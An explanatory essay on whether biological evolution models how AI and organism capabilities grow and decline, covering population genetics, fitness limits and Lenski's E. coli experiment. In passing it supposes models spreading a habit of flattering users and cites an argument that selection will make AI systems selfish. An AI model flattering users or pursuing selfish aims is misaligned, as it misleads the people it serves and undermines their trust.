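# Biological Evolution as a Model of How Capabilities Grow and Decline

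## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

Biological evolution is change in the heritable characteristics of a population over generations. It has produced wings, immune systems and the human brain, but it has also left whales without hind legs, and many species in the fossil record are extinct. Since the 1860s, writers have used it as a model of how other things, especially machines, gain and lose abilities. These abilities are usually called capabilities, meaning what an organism or an AI system can do, as measured on a task.

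In biological evolution, capabilities grow through variation and selection. Individuals differ and pass their differences to offspring. Some leave more offspring because of these differences, so useful traits accumulate. Capabilities decline when chance removes useful variants from small populations (genetic drift), abilities that no longer matter decay, bodies deteriorate with age (senescence), or whole species die out. By analogy, AI capabilities grow when developers keep and copy the better models, and decline when models lose rare knowledge, become outdated or are withdrawn from use.

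Recent writing on AI is mostly about how capabilities are gained. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, a paper on embodied AI, also discusses loss, but denies that the comparison with evolution applies to either gain or loss. It argues that AI agents undergo no heritable mutation, that selective fitness does not fit them, and that they neither age nor die. Evolutionary algorithms may simulate these processes, but designers choose the parameters and scoring rules. Whether the denial is right depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and they are easiest to define using the example of bacteria in a flask.

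### The terms, in a flask of bacteria

All the bacteria of one species in a flask of nutrient broth make up a population. Each cell has a genotype, its DNA sequence, and a phenotype, which is everything observable about it, including its shape, its chemistry and how fast it divides. A dividing cell copies its DNA and occasionally makes an error, called a mutation. Mutations arise regardless of what the cell needs, so most do nothing useful.

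Suppose a mutation cuts the time between a cell's divisions from 33 minutes to 30. After five and a half hours, a mutant has doubled eleven times and an ordinary cell ten times, so the ratio of mutants to ordinary cells has doubled. After a full day, the ratio has grown about twentyfold. Fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies that a variant leaves, relative to its competitors. In the 33 minutes an ordinary cell takes to become two, a mutant becomes 2.14 on average, an advantage of about 7%. This proportional advantage is called the selection coefficient, s, which is 0.07 here.

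The number matters because a ranking alone gives no way to predict how large a change will be. Matthen and Ariew (2002) point out that the everyday idea of fitness, an overall competitive advantage that comes from heritable traits, provides only a ranking. They call this idea "vernacular fitness".

The cells in this flask have enough food. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, used nearly the same example to show that natural selection doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. It occurs even when two strains grow in an excess of broth, as long as they divide at different speeds. But the slower strain never vanishes while both keep growing. Fixation, the point at which one variant has replaced all others, requires some limit on numbers. If an experimenter moves a drop into fresh broth each morning and throws the rest away, then eventually, barring new mutations, a drop will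 hold only one type. That type will usually be the mutant once mutants are common, but while they are rare, chance can wipe them out, an effect called genetic drift.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Richard Lewontin was an American geneticist, and his 1970 summary of natural selection is, Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, reckons, perhaps the one that people cite most. It has three parts:

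1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different phenotypes survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. In other words, fitness is heritable.

While all three hold, the population will evolve. The flask meets them. Take away heredity and the process stops: if some cells divided faster only because they sat in a warm corner, their daughters would slow down on leaving it and nothing would build up. (Price's equation, also from 1970, gives the exact bookkeeping for how far a trait's average moves.)

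DNA is not among the listed conditions. Heredity requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which genes, cytoplasm or culture can produce, as Lewontin noted. He could also point to an experiment without cells or DNA, in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the four building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added one RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, and some of them took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without it, both doubled every minute. The mutation was an advantage only when the chemical was present, so a fitness value always has to refer to both a variant and its environment.

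This generality lets anyone apply the conditions to software, but it also limits what can be concluded from them. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's own 1985 restatement as the conditional claim that a population will evolve if it has these properties. Whether a given population has them is a separate question of fact. The conditions are also minimal, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich emphasize in *The Selfish Machine*. Empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses copy themselves but have no source of mutations. Such cases are at the margins of Darwinian evolution, and someone who knows only that the three conditions hold can infer little about which traits will spread.

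### Fitness is not capability

The traits that spread need not be impressive. The Myxozoa are microscopic parasites, most of which alternate between fish and worm hosts. They are cnidarians, related to jellyfish and corals, but biologists long classed them with single-celled organisms because they spend most of their lives as a few cells. According to *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*, they lost their tissue layers, gut, nerve cells and sensory cells as they evolved from free-living ancestors.

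Chang, Neuhof and colleagues (2015), in *Genomic insights into the evolutionary origin of Myxozoa within Cnidaria*, measured how far the genome had shrunk. The myxozoan *Kudoa iwatai* has about 22.5 million base pairs of DNA and 5,533 protein-coding genes, while a free-living sea anemone has 450 million and 18,000. The myxozoan lacks whole families of genes that other animals use to lay out a body. A related parasite of salmon, *Henneguya salminicola*, has lost its mitochondrial genome and with it the ability to respire with oxygen, although the relatives sequenced in *Evolution of myxozoan mitochondrial genomes* all kept theirs. The salmon parasite does well enough without oxygen respiration that its cysts stay in the fish's muscle for life, and *Review of Major and Minor Pathogens of Adult Pacific Salmon* finds no link between infection and illness or death.

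On any test of sensing or digesting, capability has collapsed. Yet there are more than 2,180 species of Myxozoa.

A count of species shows that a lineage prospers, but not that each loss raised its carrier's fitness. *Myxozoan parasite genomes assembled from contaminated host data* raises the possibility that mutation and drift caused some of the shrinkage. *A myxozoan genome reveals mosaic evolution in a parasitic cnidarian* (Guo, Atkinson and colleagues, 2022) points to parasites in which gene families that serve parasitism have expanded. Parasitism also need not lead to simplicity. *Polypodium hydriforme*, the closest relative of the Myxozoa, is a parasite too, but it has kept its tentacles, mouth and gut, along with some 17,440 genes. The case still establishes the main point, that a lineage can thrive while its capabilities decline greatly.

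The same gap can occur in AI. A model that tops every benchmark but costs too much to run may end up with fewer copies in use than a cheap, mediocre one. Spreading successfully does not require intelligence either. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple yet manipulates mammals.

### From Butler's letter to the present

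The comparison with technology is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In July 1860, less than a year after *On the Origin of Species* was published, the American botanist Asa Gray asked readers of The Atlantic to imagine boats that could breed. Owners would keep the best boats for each use, the types would diverge into skiffs and sloops, and the in-between forms would go extinct. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas, describes this as perhaps the first analogy of its kind in print.

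Three years later the future novelist Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He applied the comparison to both growth and decline. Machines were improving far faster than any animal, but some carried useless parts left over from their ancestors, and clocks might one day go extinct as watches replaced them. Butler predicted that machines would end up supreme, and he called for their destruction. He also recognized a weakness in the analogy, which was that machines depended on people to reproduce and would until they had reproductive organs of a kind "we are hardly yet able to conceive".

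In a paper for a Cambridge discussion club around 1867, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, imagined a machine that makes others like itself without human involvement, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Turing (1950) proposed that a human experimenter build a thinking machine by writing a simple "child" program, teaching it, and trying again with a changed one. He equated the program's structure with hereditary material, the changes with mutation, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause "is not restricted to random mutations". Changes that someone proposes because they expect them to help are called directed variation, and they are among the biggest differences between biological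 evolution and the growth of capabilities.

Recent work mostly recombines these ideas. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao credit a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with the idea that artificial organisms might take control of their own evolution, and they point to AI agents that now rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the good ones. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of something similar in *Evolvable AI* (2026). Boudry disputes how near the danger is, and they answer him in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

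### Questions to put to the analogy

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things when they say that AI "evolves". Answering five questions makes the intended meaning explicit, and the table gives rough answers for the flask and for two AI cases.

| Question | Bacteria in a flask | AI models on the market | Agents that rewrite their own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the population? | The cells in the flask | Models that compete for users | The stored versions of the agent |
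| What varies? | DNA sequence | Weights, training data, design, price | The agent's code |
| What passes to copies or successors? | DNA | Weights, data, methods, borrowed ideas | The edited code |
| Who or what selects? | Speed of division in that broth | Developers and customers | A score on a test |
| At what level? | The cell | The model, the product line or the company | The version |

The market column is harder to fill in than the flask column. A bacterium inherits nearly all its DNA from one parent cell, whereas a new AI model may take its design from one company's paper and its data from somewhere else. Boudry and Friederich note that when innovations spread between lineages like this, lines of descent tangle and natural selection weakens. It also helps to distinguish the thing that is copied from the thing that interacts with the environment, which philosophers of biology call an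 "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some things get copied more than others. For a commercial model, the file of weights is copied, but customers deal with a product, which also has a price and an interface.

Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" scenario, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection comes from an open environment. Dogs evolved under breeders, while rabies evolved without them. Anyone who uses evidence from wild animals to argue about AI therefore needs to explain why AI's development resembles evolution in the wild.

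People most often skip the question of which level selection acts on, though it can push in opposite directions at two levels at once. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out normal ones, but any fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies. The mixture persists because selection within the cell favours the abnormal particles while selection among whole fungi works against them. A habit of flattering users could likewise spread among models because users like it, while ruining the company that sells them. Selection would then favour flattery among models but not among companies.

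### Hypotheses, equations and predictions

People also use analogies for different purposes, the least demanding of which is to suggest hypotheses. Darwin described his comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals in roughly this way. In an 1860 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he wrote that the comparison made his theory probable only "in some very slight degree"; the real test was whether the theory explained the facts. The comparison between evolution and AI models can be used in the same way. Small populations lose rare genes, which suggests that models trained on other models' output might lose rare knowledge, an effect researchers call model collapse. If the hypothesis is wrong, an experiment will show it, so using the analogy this way does little harm.

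A shared mathematical model is a stronger thing. Electric current in a wire and ideal fluid in a pipe obey equations of the same form, so a result for one carries over to the other, as far as both really obey the equation. Lo and Zhao attempt this for evolution and AI. In their model the environment takes one of two states in each generation, the first with probability p. A fraction f of a lineage makes the choice that succeeds in the first state, and the rest bet on the second. Those who bet wrong leave no offspring. Long-run growth is fastest when f equals p, and any other f costs the lineage, per generation, an expected loss of log growth of

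R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5, R is about 0.08, so the lineage falls roughly 8% further behind the best possible lineage in each generation. Lo and Zhao then compare three ways of closing the gap: selection alone, selection plus learning that offspring inherit, and agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. If learning is effective enough, the self-testing agents close it fastest and selection alone is slowest. This ranking is a theorem, so it holds for anything that fits the model's assumptions, which include two states and all-or-nothing success. Whether real AI development fits them is an empirical question.

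Other papers acknowledge the same limit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts biologists' equations but expects AI evolution to be "radically different" from biological evolution. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that evolutionary metaphors are imperfect but maintains that its mathematics does not depend on them. If so, the evidence for the mathematics must come from data about AI, not from fossils.

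The comparison is hardest to justify when it is used as evidence for a prediction, and this is where arguments go wrong. One example is "Evolution produced human intelligence, so evolving AI will go as far." A list of resemblances is not enough to support that conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected to the predicted feature in the original case, and that no essential part of that causal connection be known to fail in the new case. Her causal requirement is probably too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude analogies in mathematics, but it seems about right for claims about what evolution will do, because those claims are causal.

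Directed variation is an obvious causal difference between biological evolution and AI development. If the analogy fails because of it, we lose a reason to believe the predictions drawn from biology, but we don't gain a reason to think AI will progress more slowly or more safely than they imply. Turing expected this same difference to make his method faster than evolution.

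## How selection accumulates useful variants

Natural selection builds abilities by repeating one cycle. A mutation appears in a single individual and usually dies out within a few generations, but now and then one spreads until the whole population carries it. Later mutations arise in genomes that already contain it. Ronald Fisher, J.B.S. Haldane and Sewall Wright, the founders of population genetics, worked out much of the mathematics of this cycle in the 1920s and 1930s.

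### A mutation appears

Most mutations have no effect or are harmful. The distribution of fitness effects describes the range of effects mutations have and how common each is. The older way to estimate it was to shield a population from selection, let mutations accumulate and measure the change in fitness. As *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts, fitness declined when researchers did this with fruit flies, bacteria and yeast, which implied that helpful mutations are rare.

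Researchers can now examine a gene almost letter by letter. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* covers 1,957 single-letter changes that alter one protein. About 67% of them cut relative fitness to 0.6 or less, a strict cut-off that excludes milder harm. Between rounds 3 and 17 of the experiment, selection reduced the harmful share of the mutations present from about 15% to 3%.

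Beneficial mutations can be hard to find. Koufopanou, Lomas and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast*, compared DNA from related groups of yeast and found plenty of harmful mutations but no evidence of beneficial ones. They suspect that this yeast faces relatively few challenges, and a population already suited to its surroundings has little left to improve.

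### It survives or dies out

Suppose a helpful mutation arises with s = 0.01, so that carriers have 1.01 offspring on average, compared with 1 for everyone else. The number each carrier has varies by luck. If it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events, the first carrier leaves no offspring with probability e^(−1.01), or about 36%. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* derives nearly the same figure for any small advantage. More than a third of useful mutations therefore vanish in one generation.

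To find the chance of surviving for good, Fisher used a shortcut that *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains. While carriers are very rare, each one's line of descent can be studied separately from the rest of the population. Let P be the probability that a line starting from one carrier never dies out. The line dies out only if the lines of all the carrier's offspring do, which for Poisson numbers gives

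1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P).

When s is small, P is also small, and replacing the exponential with the first terms of its series gives P ≈ 2s. Haldane obtained this result in 1927. James Crow credits him as the first to compute the probability that a new favourable mutation reaches fixation, in the foreword to *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990).

For s = 0.01 the chance is about 2%. The general formula in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* divides 2s by the variance in offspring number, so the chance is lower where luck plays a larger part. The 2s approximation fails for large advantages, since no probability can exceed 1. Simulations in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, with 200,000 runs for each value of s, give results close to 2s when s is small and below 2s when it is larger.

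Two per cent sounds like poor odds, but a mutation with no effect in a population of a million has odds of one in a million. An advantage of 1% improves the chance 20,000-fold. Still, the same useful mutation has to arise about fifty times, on average, before it takes hold. (Slightly harmful mutations sometimes reach fixation as well, with a probability that the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura later calculated.)

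### It spreads and becomes the new starting point

Once a few hundred individuals carry the mutation, chance matters much less. If p is the carriers' share of the population, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, p/(1 − p), grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. The share itself changes at a rate of about

dp/dt = sp(1 − p),

which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. Going from one carrier to all but one takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a million haploid individuals (those with one copy of each gene) and s = 0.01, that is about 2,800 generations. Only around 900 of them are spent between 1% and 99%, so for most of its spread the mutation is either too rare to notice or nearly universal. The true time is somewhat shorter, because the mutations that survive tend to be those that had a lucky start.

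Selection can combine useful mutations much faster when each spreads in turn than when they must all appear at once. If one birth in 100 million brings a particular useful mutation, then in a population of a million it appears every 100 generations, takes hold after about 5,000 and takes another 2,800 to spread. Two such mutations in succession take roughly 16,000 generations. If both had to appear in the same birth, the combination would appear only once every ten billion generations. But gaining them one at a time is faster only if the first mutation is useful without the second.

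### Price's equation

Counting the carriers of one mutation is enough when individuals either have it or don't. For traits that vary by degree, such as height or speed, the American population geneticist George Price found a general formula. Give each parent a trait value z and a relative fitness w, here meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number, so that w averages 1. Let Δz be the difference between the parent and the average of its offspring. A parent with twice the average number of offspring counts double in the next generation, so the new mean is the average of w(z + Δz). Subtracting the old mean, z̄, gives

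Δz̄ = E(wz) − z̄ + E(wΔz),

where E means the average over all parents. Because w averages 1, the first two terms together are the covariance of w and z, which measures how far fitness and the trait rise and fall together. The result is Price's equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The first term of the Price equation is the change due to selection, which occurs because some parents leave more offspring than others. The second is the change due to transmission, which occurs because offspring differ from their parents. *Price's equation made clear* uses "transmission" to cover every change that does not come from selection.

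Two equally common variants might score 10 and 20 on some trait and leave 1 and 3 offspring, respectively. The mean score is 15, the average number of offspring is 2, and the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between relative fitness and score is (0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 20)/2 − 15 = 2.5. With perfect copying, the mean rises to 17.5. If copying lowers every offspring's score by one point, the transmission term is −1 and the mean rises only to 16.5. If copying lowered scores by 2.5 points, the mean would stay at 15, even though the higher-scoring variant leaves three times as many offspring.

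The derivation does not depend on genes, and *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the equation to songs and the earlier singers who influenced them. The paper also discusses the common complaint that the equation is trivial because it only rearranges known numbers. The complaint is fair as far as prediction is concerned, since calculating each generation's change requires already knowing the new covariance. In the example, if the two variants keep leaving 1 and 3 offspring and copying is perfect, the next rise is 1.5 points instead of 2.5, because three quarters of the population now has the higher score and there is less variation for selection to act on.

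When w in the Price equation counts the offspring that parents actually had, the covariance term includes the effects of luck. Suppose one of two parents scores 10 points higher than the other and leaves three offspring to the other's one. If the low scorer left only one because of an accident, the calculation gives the same result, although the cause is drift. The division between the selection and transmission terms is also partly a matter of convention. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* pairs fitness with the offspring's trait instead of the parent's. If the high scorer's offspring each lose two points in copying and the low scorer's loses none, the mean rises by 1 in both versions. The usual version divides this into 2.5 for selection and −1.5 for transmission, and the other divides it into 2 and −1.

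### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fitness can itself be the trait in Price's equation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is 0.25 in the example. So if the variants breed true and conditions stay the same, the average number of offspring rises by 25%, from 2 to 2.5.

Fisher had reached a more exact version of this in 1930, for organisms whose genes get reshuffled. His fundamental theorem of natural selection concerns the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that can be predicted by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) states that this variance equals the part of the change in mean fitness that natural selection causes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* defines that part as the change that comes from shifting gene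 frequencies while the average effect of each gene stays constant.

The theorem does not imply that populations keep getting fitter, though people often read it that way. The average effects do not stay constant. Fisher grouped the other influences on mean fitness under "deterioration of the environment", and a population can cause that deterioration itself. *The purpose of adaptation* describes a population in which each individual does better by being selfish. Selection for selfishness by itself raises mean fitness, but it also leaves everyone with more selfish neighbours, and mean fitness falls overall.

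*Host–parasite coevolution* quotes Fisher's view that evolution in associated organisms is probably more important than climate in worsening a species' environment. He expected improvement and deterioration to roughly cancel, leaving the general level of adaptation nearly constant. In the flask of bacteria, a gain in capability leaves average success unchanged even without parasites. Once every cell carries the faster-dividing mutation, the average cell leaves no more surviving descendants than before, because the experimenter still keeps only one drop a day.

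### Why recombination speeds adaptation

So far we have considered one mutation at a time. In a large population, though, a second useful mutation often appears before the first has finished spreading. With a million individuals and a selective advantage of s = 0.01, this becomes routine once useful mutations of any kind arise more often than about once in 56 million births. If the organisms reproduce by copying themselves, the two mutations are in competing lineages, and one lineage drives out the other, a process called clonal interference. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes how researchers sequence whole populations at intervals and observe beneficial mutations going extinct in this way.

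Fisher and the American geneticist Hermann Muller independently saw that recombination can bring together useful mutations from two individuals in one descendant, whereas a clonal population has to acquire them one after the other. *The maintenance of sex* adds that the benefit requires large populations, high mutation rates and mutations of small effect. Otherwise, useful mutations are rarely present at the same time to be combined.

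Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested that condition in *E. coli*. He gave the bacteria a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that lets cells transfer genes, and evolved them at low and high mutation rates. Recombination increased the speed of adaptation about three times more at the high rate, where useful mutations competed with each other. One beneficial mutation appeared in six of the high-rate lines, and it took longer to spread through the whole population without recombination.

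Recombination also helps by separating useful mutations from harmful ones. Without this separation, a useful mutation that arises in a genome full of harmful ones will usually be lost with them. Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, evolved yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex. The experiment ran for 300 generations with 11 rounds of sex, and they attribute the benefit of sex to the separation of useful mutations from harmful ones. The two explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably depends on the mutation rate and on how harsh the conditions are.

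### Fitness landscapes

The same shuffling can break up genes that work well only together. Suppose the original type has a fitness of 1.00, mutation A alone gives 0.98, mutation B alone gives 0.97, and both together give 1.05. Selection removes each mutation when it appears alone, so a large population can remain at 1.00 for a very long time, although 1.05 is two mutations away.

Wright pictured such cases as a landscape in which each genotype is a location whose height is its fitness. A peak is a genotype that no single mutation can improve, and a landscape with many peaks is rugged. When selection is strong and mutations are rare, a population moves one mutation at a time and never to a lower fitness. *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* calls such routes accessible paths. The population stops at the first peak it reaches, which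 may be a low one.

Researchers can now study how often this happens in nature by measuring thousands of genotypes at once. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* maps how strongly a bacterial protein, TetR, represses a gene. From a typical variant, the shortest path a population could follow to a high peak was 7.5 mutations long, compared with 5.4 for a direct route that ignored whether each mutation strengthened or weakened repression.

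*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports a less favorable result, with only a minority of simulated populations reaching a high peak. Still, almost three times as many did so as on landscapes with the same heights shuffled at random. Real landscapes seem to be rugged enough to trap most populations but more orderly than random ones. Height in both studies is the strength of gene regulation, which is a capability and only a stand-in for fitness.

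Large populations find useful mutations more easily, but their size can be a handicap on rugged fitness landscapes. In simulations in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, mid-sized populations explored these landscapes more broadly than large ones and reached higher peaks. The advantage disappeared on smooth landscapes, where all populations eventually reach the same peak and large ones get there sooner.

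### How fast selection can work

Even on a smooth landscape, replacing one variant with another involves deaths. In 1957 Haldane calculated how many by counting "selective deaths", the extra deaths that individuals suffer because they lack the new variant. Offspring that they fail to have also count. Each generation there are s(1 − p)N selective deaths, where s is the variant's advantage, p is its frequency and N is the population size. Adding these up over the whole spread, with the logistic equation for the speed, gives a total of N ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the variant's initial frequency. The total doesn't depend on s, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer.

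For a variant that starts at one in 10,000, the total number of deaths due to selection before it replaces the alternative is 9.2 times the population size in haploids and, in a typical case, 18.4 times in organisms with two copies of each gene. Haldane used 30 times as a cautious figure. He also guessed that a species could sustain a selection intensity of only about 10% per generation, which gave one replacement every 300 generations.

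When biologists began comparing proteins between species, the differences seemed to have accumulated faster than Haldane's limit allowed. This problem, known as "Haldane's dilemma", led Kimura to propose in 1968 that most of the changes were neutral and so not subject to the limit. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, find the limit much weaker than it looked. Haldane's second step compares the average individual with an ideal one that carries every spreading variant at once, but as Warren Ewens pointed out in 1970, such an individual probably doesn't exist. Ewens used the best individual likely to exist among a million instead, which reduced the spacing between substitutions to about 20 generations for s = 0.01.

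The rate of replacement is still limited, because parents produce a finite number of surplus offspring. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1971 that if each adult leaves k offspring who could survive in the absence of selection, replacements must be at least ln(1/p₀)/ln(k) generations apart, where p₀ is the new variant's starting frequency. Haldane's 10% corresponds to k = 1.1, which gives 97 generations, while k = 2 would give 13.

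Matheson and colleagues were the first to directly measure the share of deaths that are selective, which Haldane had put at 10%. Using records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, in eight growing conditions, they found that between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. The result can't simply be applied to elephants or people, because it comes from experimental plots of a plant that makes many seeds. But it does show that Haldane's figure was a guess and not a general ceiling.

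Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information by how improbable a genotype would be by chance. Fixing a variant that began at frequency p₀ then adds log₂(1/p₀) bits, which is Haldane's cost of replacing one variant with another, in different units. Under Kimura's assumptions, selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained around 100 million bits (about 12 megabytes) since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) puts the useful information in the human genome at 49 megabytes or more, by an admittedly naive reading.

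The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex raises the limit. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Mutation alone gains the population up to about one bit per generation, while recombination raises the gain to the order of √G bits because it keeps recreating a spread of fitness of about that size for selection to work on. For a genome of 100 million bits, that could mean 10,000 bits per generation.

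Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this and defends a limit of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per couple, which is one bit for a couple with four. His main objection is that fitness is more like a product of gene effects than a sum, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails. This weakens MacKay's model less than it seems to, because only the ranking of individuals matters in the model, and a product of positive numbers ranks them exactly as the sum of their logarithms does. Worden's objection is stronger for proteins and organs in which one change is useless without another, which is the problem of rugged landscapes again.

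Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a bound that does not depend on additive fitness. They define information as how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. If selection makes one DNA letter certain where all four were equally likely, that is two bits. The most a population can gain per generation is

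kNC,

where N is the population size, C measures how unequal the individuals' fitnesses are, and k is now 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. For a given C, this exceeds the early limits by a factor of about N.

The early limits hold when selection on each gene is strong. Weak selection requires far less variation in fitness per bit, because it makes useful variants slightly more likely at many places in the genome without guaranteeing them at any one place. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 individuals maintained 88 bits across 1,000 genes, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, with hardly any variation in fitness.

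All these limits apply to information that enters a population through unequal births and deaths. They don't constrain directed variation, where whoever proposes a change can also supply information. Populations may also fall far short of the bound. With an effective population of 10,000 and modest differences in fitness, the bound would allow 600 bits per generation, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

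## What evolving populations have gained in experiments, and whether evolution has a direction

The longest direct measurement of how fast selection works comes from twelve flasks of *E. coli* that the American biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988, all from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh broth, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and let it compete with its descendants.

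The experiment is still running. The bacteria reached 80,000 generations in August 2024 (Barrick Lab, *80,000 Generations*). They reached 82,000 in Texas before returning to Michigan State University, where Lenski ran the experiment for three decades (Mauger 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*). The same number of human generations would take about two million years.

### A fitness curve that slows without levelling off

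To measure fitness, researchers mix an evolved population with a reference strain that forms colonies of a different colour. They let both grow in the usual broth and count colonies before and after. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two growth rates. A mutant that doubles eleven times while the reference strain doubles ten times has w = 1.1.

For the first 2,000 generations or so, fitness rose in steps as mutations with large effects took over one after another, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection*. Then it rose more and more slowly, which looked like the approach to a ceiling. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. The first has a ceiling at 1.70:

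w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431),

where t is the number of generations. The second is a power law, which has no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095.

Under the power law, once t is large, a tenfold increase in generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. The curve gives a fitness of 1.46 after 10,000 generations and 1.72 after 60,000. It doesn't reach 2 until about generation 286,000, which the populations would reach early in the next century.

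The power law fitted better than the curve with a ceiling. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later measurements closely, while the other curve underestimated them. For *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, compared with predictions of 3.9% from the power law and 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling.

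These results don't rule out a ceiling, since a sufficiently distant one would be consistent with the same data. But even when extended over millions of generations, the power law only predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve in ideal conditions.

The slowdown in growth is better established than its cause. Wiser's team reproduced the power law with a model that combines clonal interference with diminishing returns, meaning that a useful mutation helps less in a genome that is already fit. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) shows that a slowing curve alone hardly distinguishes between rival models, including some in which mutations don't interact. Wiser (2015) found the same kind of curve in populations of self-copying computer programs. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and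 their ability to predict fitness*, found diminishing returns in fission yeast and could predict adaptation in several species from a landscape shaped like a power law.

Fink and Manhart (2026) show in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that the numbers also depend on how one defines fitness. Suppose mutant A grows 100-fold in a day while the ordinary strain beside it grows 50-fold, and mutant B grows 30-fold while the ordinary strain beside it grows 16-fold. Lenski's measure, the ratio of growth rates, is 1.18 for A and 1.23 for B, so B is fitter. But A's numbers relative to its competitor doubled that day, while B's rose about 1.9-fold, so A is fitter if fitness is measured per day.

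The quantity w measures only how well the bacteria do in this broth at this temperature. The same populations lost some abilities they no longer used.

### The population that came to use citrate

The fitness curve omits the most striking change in the flasks because the standard competition test doesn't work for the population in which it occurred.

The broth contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. The recipe dates from 1950, when citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in a different kind of experiment, and nobody took it out. *E. coli* can't normally take up citrate when oxygen is present, so for 15 years the bacteria in the flasks couldn't use it as food. Then, in 2003, one flask turned cloudy with extra cells.

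The change needed at least two steps. By generation 31,500, a cell had duplicated a stretch of DNA, which placed a copy of the gene *citT* next to a switch that works in the presence of oxygen. The gene makes a transporter that brings citrate in and pushes other useful molecules, such as succinate, out. This exchange gave the cells only a little extra food. A later mutation switched on a second transporter, which recovers the succinate and lets the exchange continue. By generation 33,000, cells with both mutations dominated the flask.

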